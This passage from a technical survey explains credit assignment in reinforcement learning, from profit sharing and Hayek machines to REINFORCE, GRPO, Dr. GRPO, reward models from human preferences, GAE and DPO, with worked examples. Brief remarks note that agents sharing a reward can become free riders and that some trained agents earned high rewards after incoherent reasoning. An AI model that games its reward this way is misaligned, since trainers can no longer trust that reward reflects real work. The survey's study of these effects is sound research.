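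Matsui and Ohwada concluded that any γ up to and including 1 is acceptable, as long as the program never chooses an action with certainty and never favours a weaker action over a stronger one. They guarantee only that some useful action has an average probability at least as high as that of any useless one. The two could therefore tie, and a program stuck in a tie would keep wasting steps. They left out the proofs for lack of space.

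Kawai and colleagues set the stricter requirement that the probability of every useless action fall to zero. They found that any γ below 1 achieves this for programs that choose in proportion to strength. They extended the result to longer loops made up of rules that are useful in other episodes, but only when each action always has the same effect. In their simulation of a case with random effects, the loops still died out, but more slowly as γ approached 1.

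They also tested the benefit on a line of positions with the goal at position 250. The program had 40 possible moves, from 19 places back to 20 places forward, and each move had a 20% chance of failing. The theorem allows a γ of at most 0.025 here, but the program earned more reward per step with a γ of 0.7, because credit reached further back while loops still faded at a reasonable rate.

Koujaku, Watanabe and Igarashi (2012), in *A Rationally Oriented Forgettable Profit Sharing*, warned that such relaxed methods may leave many irrational loops behind. They let the program reward loops at first and then forget the credit it had given them. In their simulations of long tasks, this method learned more efficiently than conventional profit sharing. Uemura and Tatsumi (2004), in *About the Reinforcement Function for Profit Sharing*, proposed a different constraint on the shares and showed that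 the shares can become constant once learning is over.

### Agents that did not earn the reward

The same problem arises when several agents learn in one environment. Suppose one robot clears a path and a second robot carries a box along it to the goal. If only the second robot is rewarded, the first has no reason to clear the path again. But if every robot is rewarded, one that only drove in circles would learn to keep doing so. Language-model agents that share a reward can become free riders in the same way.

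Miyazaki and Kobayashi (1999), in *Rationality of Reward Sharing in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much the other agents may receive. The agent that reaches the goal gets the direct reward R, and each of the others gets an indirect reward μR. The learners keep the rationality of profit sharing if and only if:

$$\mu < \frac{M-1}{M^{W}\left(1-(1/M)^{W_0}\right)(n-1)\,L}$$

M is now the largest number of rules of any kind that compete in one state, and L is still the largest number of useful ones. W is the maximum episode length for the agent that receives the direct reward, W_0 is the maximum for the other agents, and n is the number of agents.

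When shares shrink by a factor of M with each step back from the reward, the first step of the successful agent's episode receives R/M^{W−1}, the smallest share in that episode. An agent that went in circles for W_0 steps could collect at most μR(1 + 1/M + … + 1/M^{W_0−1}) for its useless rule. Rearranged, the bound requires this total, multiplied by L and by n − 1, the number of other agents, to be less than that smallest share.

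With two agents, M = 2, L = 1 and episodes of 3 steps, the successful agent's shares are 1, 1/2 and 1/4 of the reward, and the idle agent's useless rule could receive up to 1.75μ. So 1.75μ must be less than 1/4, and μ must be below 1/7. This limit falls to 1/28 with five agents and 3-step episodes, and to 1/1023 with two agents and 10-step episodes.

For long episodes, then, the bound allows almost no sharing. It also applies equally to every agent that receives the indirect reward, so a robot that cleared the path gets the same fraction as one that drove in circles. The bound limits the harm from rewarding idle agents, but it doesn't identify which agents helped.

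### Economies that conserve credit

Another approach makes each step pay for its place in the sequence. Holland's bucket brigade does this in part, but Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber pointed out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001) that it does not conserve credit. Money can appear from nothing, which may cause inflation. For example, the system replaces bankrupt rules with new ones and gives each a starting sum that no other rule has paid.

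In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed learning systems in which only external reward and consumption could change the total amount of credit. Under this rule alone, agents (here, small programs with their own money) could still steal from one another and use the money in ways that didn't help the system as a whole. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, prevented this with strict property rights.

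At any moment, one agent in a Hayek machine owns the right to act. The agents bid for this right, and the highest bidder pays the current owner, takes one action, and keeps any reward plus the payment from the next buyer. Suppose A buys the right for 400 and sells it to B for 450, B sells it to C for 480, and C reaches a reward of 500. Their profits are 50, 30 and 20. These profits plus the 400 that A paid the previous owner equal the reward of 500, so the trades create no extra credit.

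An agent gains nothing from a loop in this economy as long as prices are steady. If it pays 450 and returns the system to the same state, it can expect only 450 from the next buyer, however often it repeats the loop. An idle agent must also buy its place. This protection works without shrinking credit towards the start of the episode, because an early agent can charge nearly the full reward if its action makes success likely.

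Baum also separated an agent's wealth from its bid, whereas in Holland's scheme a rule's bid rises automatically with its strength. New agents in a Hayek machine get their starting money from a parent, which later receives a share of their profits. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) explains that at equilibrium each agent has an incentive to bid the expected value of the current state and to take the best action there. It also describes a later version in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. The designers of that version proved that the overall policy is optimal when no agent can gain by changing its own bid.

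Such an equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. Baum and Igor Durdanovic had reported that a Hayek machine found five rules that could solve a block-stacking task at any height. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt the most recent version, Hayek4, with some changes. When they supplied the five rules themselves, the system built stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 attempts. When it had to find the rules, it typically reached 5 blocks and stopped improving. Newly created agents could always outbid the established ones, which probably disrupted working solutions.

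The same system did learn a small maze in which two positions looked identical but required opposite moves, using one bit of memory to tell them apart. After about 1,000 attempts, only 8 agents remained of a population that had at times exceeded 1,000, and all of them bid 100, the full reward. Yet one learned route contained a detour in which one agent set the bit to 1, the next moved north, and a third set the bit back to 0. The move north didn't depend on the bit, but the rule for it had come to require a 1. Each agent bought the right to act for 100 and sold it for 100, so the extra steps cost nothing apart from a small tax on computing time.

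## Why can reinforcement fine-tuning give every token the same credit?

When profit sharing adds equal shares to each rule's strength, a useless action can receive three times as much credit as the action that reached the goal. Reinforcement fine-tuning also gives every step the same credit, over episodes of thousands of tokens, but it needs neither shrinking shares nor prices to limit loops. This is because the credit changes the probabilities of tokens instead of the strengths of rules, and raising one token's probability lowers the probability of its alternatives.

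### The REINFORCE gradient

Ronald Williams published the basic method, REINFORCE, in 1992. Its aim is to raise the expected reward J over everything the model might write. Let q be the task, o a complete output, R(o) its reward and θ the model's weights. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the derivation for language models, which takes four steps:

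1. The expected reward is the sum over all outputs of probability times reward: J = Σ π(o | q) R(o).
2. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so ∇J = Σ R(o) ∇π(o | q).
3. Because ∇π = π ∇log π, this sum is an average over outputs sampled from the model: ∇J = E[R(o) ∇log π(o | q)].
4. The probability of an output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

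$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,R(o)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big]$$

The trainer samples an output, scores it and multiplies every token's log-probability gradient by the same reward. The update excludes text returned by a tool, because the model's weights do not determine that text's probability. For example, in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to search Wikipedia and left the retrieved documents out of the update.

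The derivation allows tokens to contribute unequally. The rewards of all outputs that share the same text up to some point and continue with the same token average out to Q, the expected value after that token. The reward of one output is thus a noisy sample of a different Q for each of its tokens.

Suppose an assistant opens one of two files, each half the time. It succeeds in 30% of attempts after opening the first file and 20% after opening the second. Training changes the log-odds of opening the first file, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the second's. Each success after the first file raises the log-odds by 0.5 times a small learning rate, and each success after the second lowers it by the same amount. Leaving out the learning rate, the average change per attempt is 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.20 × 0.5 = +0.025. If the choice of file didn't affect success, the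 two terms would cancel.

### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline b is a number that the trainer subtracts from the reward before multiplying. It leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla\log\pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\big] = b\sum_{o_t}\nabla\pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

This works for any baseline b that does not depend on the token itself, although b may depend on everything before it. If b is the expected value V, the credit becomes an estimate of the advantage.

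The baseline does change the noise. Suppose a step makes no difference to the outcome of a task the model solves 90% of the time. Without a baseline, nine attempts in ten raise the probability of whatever the model chose at that step. Subtracting 0.9 turns the rewards of 1 and 0 into +0.1 and −0.9, which cuts the variance of these updates to a tenth. For a task the model solves 25% of the time, the best constant baseline removes only a quarter of the variance.

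### Eight attempts at one task

Many trainers used to get the baseline from a critic, as in proximal policy optimization (PPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO to avoid this. The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same task instead and gives every token of attempt i the advantage

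$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Every token of a successful attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and every token of a failed one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The rarer result gets the larger number, and the eight advantages add up to zero:

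| Successes out of 8 | Each token of a success | Each token of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight. Wang and colleagues (2026) do this, which changes the values for two successes to +1.62 and −0.54.

Including the attempt's own reward in the group mean is harmless, although it seems to break the rule that the baseline must not depend on the token. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that, for a group of G attempts, R − mean equals (G − 1)/G times the difference between the attempt's reward and the mean reward of the *other* attempts. For a group of eight, that shrinks each update by an eighth without changing its direction. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) is the version that leaves the attempt's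 own reward out of the mean.

GRPO can also reuse a batch of attempts for several updates. The model changes after the first update, so the trainer weights each token's term by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clips ratios that are too far from 1. On the first update, all the ratios are 1.

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group gives no training signal about the task. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) At a success rate of 25%, about 10% of groups are wasted. At 5% the figure is 66%, and at 1% it is 92%. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts per question, which would lower the 92% to 53%.

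### Differences from profit sharing

| | Grefenstette's profit sharing | Additive profit sharing | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training stores | A strength for each rule, which forecasts the final reward | A running total of credit for each rule | The model's weights only |
| Share for each step | Equal | Usually smaller for earlier steps | Equal |
| What the reward is compared with | The rule's own record | Nothing | Other attempts at the same task |
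| Effect of a failure (reward 0) | Lowers the strength of every rule that fired | None | Lowers the probability of the steps taken, provided another attempt succeeded |
| How the program chooses | At odds set by the strengths | Often at odds set by the strengths | At the probabilities the model gives |

The last row matters most in the long run. Under Grefenstette's plan, the rules for opening the two files would settle at strengths near 0.30 and 0.20, so the program would keep opening the worse file 40% of the time. REINFORCE stores no forecast to settle at, and it keeps raising the log-odds of the better file as long as the model sometimes tries both.

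It also treats loops differently. Take the state where action a reaches the goal, for a reward of 1, and action b leads back to the same state. If the model chooses b with probability p, each use of b pushes b's log-odds up by 1 − p, and the final a pushes them down by p. An episode contains p/(1 − p) loops on average, so the average push is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-p) - p = 0$$

With p = 0.5, an episode with three loops raises b by 1.0. An episode with no loops lowers it by only 0.5, but such episodes are eight times as common. GRPO makes no update because every attempt earns a reward of 1, so every advantage is zero.

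Additive profit sharing with equal shares reinforces b every time it fires, and nothing lowers b's strength. A few early loops can make b the strongest rule, and a program that always picks the strongest rule would then loop forever.

REINFORCE doesn't remove harmless loops. A developer who wants shorter episodes has to make wasted steps lower the expected reward, for instance with a turn limit. Attempts with many loops then fail more often than the rest of their group, and training makes looping less likely.

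### Training on successes only

Rejection sampling is a simpler way to learn from outcomes. The trainer samples several attempts, discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the rest. Expert iteration repeats this in rounds, and each round's model produces the attempts for the next.

The gradient for imitating an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probability gradients. Keeping a success multiplies that sum by 1, and discarding a failure multiplies it by 0. The first update is therefore REINFORCE with no baseline. As in additive profit sharing, failures contribute nothing to the update, but the credit still adjusts probabilities, so a harmless loop becomes neither more nor less likely on average. Later updates in the same round differ from REINFORCE because the model keeps imitating attempts by an older version of itself. If it imitated them perfectly, it would loop as often as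 the successful attempts did.

DeepSeek combined ordinary fine-tuning with reinforcement learning to train its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes starting the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then applying reinforcement learning, then rejection sampling with ordinary fine-tuning, and finally a second round of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the rejection-sampling stage used about 800,000 examples, some of them unrelated to reasoning.

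A model that imitates successful attempts learns quickly but can stop improving. *ArCHer* (2024), which introduced a method for training agents over many turns, compared it with a model that imitated the best 10% of recent attempts. The imitating model generally learned very fast, but it often levelled off below the best result and did not improve with more data.

### The price in noise

If a quarter of attempts succeed, one pass-or-fail result carries at most

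$$-0.25\log_2 0.25 - 0.75\log_2 0.75 \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

At a success rate of 5% the limit is 0.29 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08 bits. Zhang cites a software setup where runs averaged about 64 turns. Identifying one decisive turn among 64 takes 6 bits, so even a perfect method would need at least eight outcomes at 0.81 bits each.

REINFORCE needs many more attempts. In the example of the two files, the average push towards the better file, in GRPO's units, is 0.025/0.433 ≈ 0.058 per attempt, while individual pushes vary around that average by about 0.5. The accumulated signal matches the accumulated noise only after about 75 attempts, and is twice the noise after about 300. A step that makes no difference to the outcome receives the same noise but no signal, so its probability drifts at random.

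Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how this affects search. If a model finds the key document and then misstates the answer, training makes the good search less likely. Training also reinforces redundant searches when the model could have answered correctly without searching.

Zhang's survey also contains an estimate for long episodes. Zhang claims that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in single-turn reasoning. The only support is a formula in which the gradient's total variance grows in proportion to T × Var[R], where T is the number of actions.

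That formula does not establish the claim by itself. Variance is a squared quantity, so 100 times the variance means 10 times the noise. The formula also covers the gradient as a whole. The noise in a single action's own term depends on the variance of the reward, which can't exceed 0.25 for a pass-or-fail score, however long the episode. The true penalty depends on how much of the outcome each turn controls and on whether the turns adjust the same weights. Compared with a single turn that decides the outcome alone:

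| Assumption about the 100 turns | Signal-to-noise ratio | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One turn decides the outcome, and each turn adjusts its own weights | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| One turn decides the outcome, and all turns adjust the same weights | 10 times worse | 100 times as many |
| Each turn has a hundredth of the effect and adjusts its own weights | 100 times worse | 10,000 times as many |

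Zhang's figure is right for the number of attempts under the second assumption, and for the ratio itself under the third. A language model uses the same weights in every turn, but the updates from different situations probably overlap only partly. So when one turn decides the outcome, the model should fall between the first two rows.

The comparison also counts a whole reasoning answer as one action. In Zhang's examples, a competition answer by DeepSeek-R1 has about 23,000 tokens and the software run has about 131,000. The software run is less than six times as long, and much of it is probably input that the model did not write.

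### Length bias and its corrections

Unlike REINFORCE, GRPO as first published adds up the terms for all the tokens in a response and divides the total by the response's length. If a failed response has an advantage of −0.58, each token gets −0.0058 when the response has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 when it has 1,000. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that this favours shorter correct responses and longer incorrect ones.

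The result about harmless loops also no longer holds with this division. Suppose an assistant has made a mistake that guarantees failure, whatever it does next. Attempts with more loops are longer and receive a smaller penalty per token, so the average update now makes looping more likely.

The bias makes it harder to tell why DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained from outcomes without any example solutions, wrote longer and longer responses during training. Many people took this growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. According to *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, R1-Zero's correct responses averaged 4,965 characters and its incorrect ones 8,206, compared with 621 and 1,039 for the base model. Some of the gap between correct and incorrect responses may exist because hard questions take more work and are answered incorrectly more often.

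The same researchers proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant instead of the response's length and no longer divides by the standard deviation. With two successes in eight, the advantages become +0.75 for each success and −0.25 for each failure. In their test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO limited their length and made incorrect responses much shorter. Five open-source implementations of PPO also divided by length, although PPO's formula, as the researchers state it, does not.

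Other experiments also link training on failures to longer outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) compared two models trained by filtered fine-tuning, and the one trained on both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than the one trained on correct responses alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate.

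Dropping the division by the standard deviation addresses a second bias. In a group of eight attempts, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.33 if one attempt succeeds and 0.5 if four do. Dividing by it makes both 1, which gives very hard and very easy tasks more weight relative to those the model solves about half the time.

GRPO weights each token by its own probability ratio, and these ratios become noisy in long responses. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) replaces them with their geometric mean over the whole response. If three tokens have become 0.5, 1 and 2 times as likely, GRPO weights them by those numbers before clipping, while GSPO weights all three by 1. GSPO still divides by the length of the response, as the formula in *HISPO* (2026) shows, so it does not remove the length bias.

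*ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on a sequence of tasks, uses GSPO throughout and credits it with more stable training over long episodes. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that GSPO's benefit may come from clipping whole responses rather than from the averaged ratio. In a preliminary test for that paper, researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without the ratio, and the two learning curves mostly overlapped.

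### Results with one score per episode

In early 2025, R1-Zero showed that a model could learn to reason at length when rewarded only for correct answers and the required format. Its output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek added other training stages for R1.

The gains from outcome training depend on the starting model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* applied Dr. GRPO to Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 3.3 to 6.8. After additional pretraining on mathematical text, the same model's average rose from 6.0 to 14.8. This fits how Dr. GRPO compares rewards within a group of answers to the same task, since a model that never solves the task gets no signal from it.

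Researchers have also used outcome training for software repair. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that SWE-RL, trained with GRPO and rewarded for how closely its patches matched the real ones, solved 41.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Newer models solve about twice as many.

Giving every token the same credit is still the usual approach. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that methods without a critic dominate current practice and that nearly all methods assign credit from complete outcomes. They group the sources of the score into reward models trained on preferences, rules such as answer checks and unit tests, and language models that act as judges.

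### Failures over several turns

Zhang cites two experiments as evidence that episodic credit breaks down in multi-turn training. Neither isolates the way credit is assigned.

The first is *ArCHer*, which trains a critic to value whole utterances and uses its estimates to update the tokens within each one. In a game of Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score for which PPO needed more than 100,000. However, an unknown part of that gap arises because ArCHer reuses old samples, while PPO discards them after each update. PPO also has a critic, so it did not give every token the same credit. The game also subtracted one point for each question that did not end it, so the reward was not a single score at the end.

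The second is *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a system for training agents in small environments. The researchers used models with 0.5 billion parameters for a betting game (Bandit), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and a slippery grid (Frozen Lake), and a model with 3 billion for online shopping (WebShop). Episodes had at most five turns. In the betting game and the puzzle, the agents improved at first and then collapsed. Their reasoning had been varied, but they began repeating the same few phrases, a failure the researchers call the "echo trap".

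In Frozen Lake with PPO, a sharp drop in the spread of rewards at update 40 gave early warning of the collapse in average reward at update 90. A narrow spread means that attempts at the same task earn similar rewards, which leaves little to learn from. Training only on the half of the tasks with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that environment.

Zhang attributes the echo trap to episodic credit that is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments only partly support this. PPO's critic gives different tokens different credit, but in the betting game and the puzzle it only delayed the collapse. In Frozen Lake, where chance makes it harder for the critic to estimate value, GRPO was more stable than PPO. Both methods succeeded at online shopping. The betting game has only one turn, so spreading credit over several turns cannot explain the collapse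 there.

There is better evidence that outcome rewards fail to sustain useful reasoning. In the box-pushing puzzle, the agents' reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 updates, and agents trained without written reasoning did about as well. Some agents earned high rewards after incoherent reasoning. *RAGEN-2* (2026) found that, across its training configurations, reasoning stayed fluent but had less and less to do with the task. This drift began well before success rates fell, and the usual check, which measures how varied the outputs are, did not detect it.

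A comparison by Wang and colleagues (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of credit assignment. They trained search agents with GRPO and with an otherwise identical method that also credits each search by how much the retrieved documents raise the probability of the correct answer, using the same number of questions and attempts for both. Over seven question-answering benchmarks, the additional credit raised exact-match accuracy by 1.03 percentage points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.80 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also gave the agents something to learn from in over 97% of the groups in which every attempt had failed. The agents made at most three searches per question, so the result is weak evidence about runs of 70 turns. The method also adds new information instead of only dividing the final reward more finely.

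## How does a reward model trained on whole responses divide credit?

Wang and colleagues could credit each search because every question had a known answer. A tactful letter or a clear explanation has no answer key or test to check it against. For such work, a trainer can ask people which of two outputs is better, fit a reward model to their choices and use the model's score as the outcome reward. Because people compare whole outputs, the credit each step gets depends on how the trainer fits the model and uses its score.

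### Fitting step rewards to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tried this on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and either chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. Meanwhile, the agent kept learning from the rewards the reward model predicted, and the researchers kept refitting that model to the growing set of choices.

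The reward model gives each step a reward r̂, based on what the agent observed and did. The probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² depends on the sums:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp\sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains its general form, in which each item has a strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i/(p_i + p_j). Here a clip's strength is e raised to the power of its total reward. Researchers still use the formula, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) adopts it as the standard framework.

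Suppose the model assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 to the three steps of one clip, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0 to the three steps of another. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. (Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.71.) Training tries to reduce the loss, which is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if they choose the second.

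When the first clip is chosen, the loss pushes the reward for each of its three steps up with a force of 0.27, and the reward for each step in the other clip down with the same force. A single comparison therefore spreads credit as evenly as episodic credit does. The model can separate the steps only because similar steps recur in many clips. A robot's fall appears mostly in rejected clips, so training lowers its reward. If a movement is equally common in chosen and rejected clips, its reward is pushed up about as often as down.

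With 700 comparisons, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on all eight robotics tasks. With 1,400 comparisons that a program generated from the true reward, they did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned model rewarded any behaviour that usually came before high reward, so the agents received credit earlier. In the racing game Enduro, contractors favoured any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent beat one trained on the game's own score. However, the researchers ran each human-feedback experiment only once.

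### Different credit, same predictions

Take a simplified version of the repair in which every attempt has three steps: read the error report, edit one file and run the tests. People compare whole attempts. Two reward models could give the steps these rewards:

| Step | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the error report | 0 | +1 |
| Fixes the right file | +2 | +1 |
| Edits the wrong file instead | 0 | −1 |
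| Runs the tests | 0 | 0 |
| **Total with the right file** | **2** | **2** |
| **Total with the wrong file** | **0** | **0** |

Both models predict that people prefer the successful attempt with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88, and more comparisons of such attempts could not distinguish the models. But model 2 gives reading the report as much credit as the fix, and it scores the wrong edit as harmful, while model 1 scores it as neutral.

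Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, describe the general case. Choose any function Φ of the situation and change the rewards to

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an episode, each intermediate Φ is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain. If both attempts start from the same request and Φ is zero at the end, the difference between their totals doesn't change. Setting Φ to 1 after the report and to 0 everywhere else turns model 1 into model 2.

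This ambiguity disappears once an accurate critic computes advantages. Suppose the assistant picks the right file half the time. Under model 1, the expected future reward is 1 both before and after reading the report, so reading has an advantage of 0, the right edit +1 and the wrong edit −1. Under model 2, reading gives a reward of 1 but lowers the expected future reward from 1 to 0, so its advantage is again 0, and the edits again get +1 and −1. The best policy is also the same under both models. The ambiguity can still cause problems if the step rewards themselves are used as credit or if the critic is inaccurate.

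Comparisons of short clips narrow down the reward for each step more than comparisons of whole responses do. Clips usually begin and end in different situations, so the leftover values of Φ differ between them and change the predictions. Comparing clips of equal length still can't reveal a constant added to every step, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to average zero. When people only compare answers to the same prompt, the model could add any amount to the scores of all the answers to that prompt without changing a prediction, so the scores don't reliably rank answers to different prompts.

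### One score and a penalty at every token

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022, set the pattern for assistants. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to score the better answer in each pair higher, with one number for the whole answer.
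3. The fine-tuned model answered new prompts, and PPO adjusted it to earn higher scores. Each answer was one episode.

The reward in the third stage has two parts, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out token by token. The reward model's score R(x, y) for answer y to prompt x counts only at the last token, T. At every token, the trainer also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model that entered the third stage, π_ref:

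$$r_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} + \begin{cases}R(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With β = 0.05, a token that has become twice as likely lowers the reward by 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ 0.035, and a token that has become half as likely raises it by the same amount. This penalty is applied at the token that caused it, whereas the score for the whole answer arrives at the end.

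A critic uses the reward model's score for the whole response to assign credit to earlier tokens. OpenAI initialized InstructGPT's critic from the reward model, then trained it to predict the final score from partial responses.

### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO usually turns the critic's forecasts into credit with a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, developed for teaching simulated robots to walk. The first part measures how far each step changed the forecast V, including any reward on the way. The second adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

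$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \qquad\qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The discount factor γ is usually 1 for language models. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly later events count towards a step's credit.

Take an episode of three steps that ends in a score of 1, and leave out the drift penalty. The critic forecasts 0.5 at the start, 0.8 after the first step and 0.6 after the second. The changes are 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 1 − 0.6 = +0.4. With λ = 0.9, the third step gets +0.4, the second gets −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = +0.16, and the first gets 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.16 ≈ +0.44:

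| Step | Forecast before | Change (δ) | Credit, λ = 0 | Credit, λ = 0.9 | Credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.3 | +0.30 | +0.44 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.20 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 |

With λ = 0, each step's credit depends only on how the next forecast compares with the one before the step, much as each rule's credit in the bucket brigade depends on the strength of the next rule. With λ = 1, a step's credit is the final score minus the forecast just before it, which is a Monte Carlo estimate with a baseline. The second step lowered the forecast in an episode that ended well, so its credit is negative at λ = 0 and positive at λ = 1.

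### When the critic is wrong

Suppose the first step is a confident opening sentence that doesn't affect the final score. The true expected value after it is still 0.5, so the critic's 0.8 is too high by 0.3. With λ = 0, training gives the sentence +0.3 every time the assistant writes it, although the correct credit is zero. More episodes don't help, because the error is the same in each one. R6 caused the same problem for the bucket brigade in Grefenstette's example.

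With λ = 1, the critic's forecast after the sentence doesn't affect the sentence's credit, which averages 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 over many episodes. In general, the critic's error is multiplied by 1 − λ in the sentence's credit, so λ = 0.9 reduces an error of 0.3 to 0.03. The error also lowers the credit of whatever follows the sentence by 0.3, but because this applies equally to every possible next step, it acts as a baseline and does no harm on average. Likewise, a critic that overrates all openings by the same amount doesn't favour any of them.

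Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise, since it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data. But the noise from setting λ = 1 also hurts training, so trainers compromise between the two.

A language model's critic begins as a copy of the reward model. Forecasting is particularly hard for it at first, because the reward model learned only from finished answers and the critic must forecast from half-written ones. Zhang reports that the quality of PPO's token-level forecasts remains debated. Most current training avoids the question by using no critic, although Yang and colleagues note that some researchers see benefits in critics for long tasks.

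### Implicit credit in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a critic nor a separate reward model. It rests on a known solution to the problem that PPO works on. For a whole-answer reward R and a drift penalty of strength β, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, and Z(x) cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. The trainer can then fit the assistant directly to the comparisons, by making the ratio π/π_ref larger for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

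That derivation treats a whole answer as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeated it with each token as an action. The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so each token has an implicit reward of β log(π/π_ref). They proved that, for the best policy, this reward equals

$$r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where V* is the expected future reward, less the drift penalty, under that policy. This is the token's advantage. It is also the formula for equivalent rewards, with V* in the place of Φ. Of all the reward assignments that fit the comparisons, DPO therefore singles out the one that already measures each token against expectation.

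The proof assumes that both answers start from the same prompt and run to their end, that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula for summed token rewards, and that each new state is the old text plus the chosen token, with no randomness. The equation holds for the best policy, but a real model learns from a limited set of comparisons.

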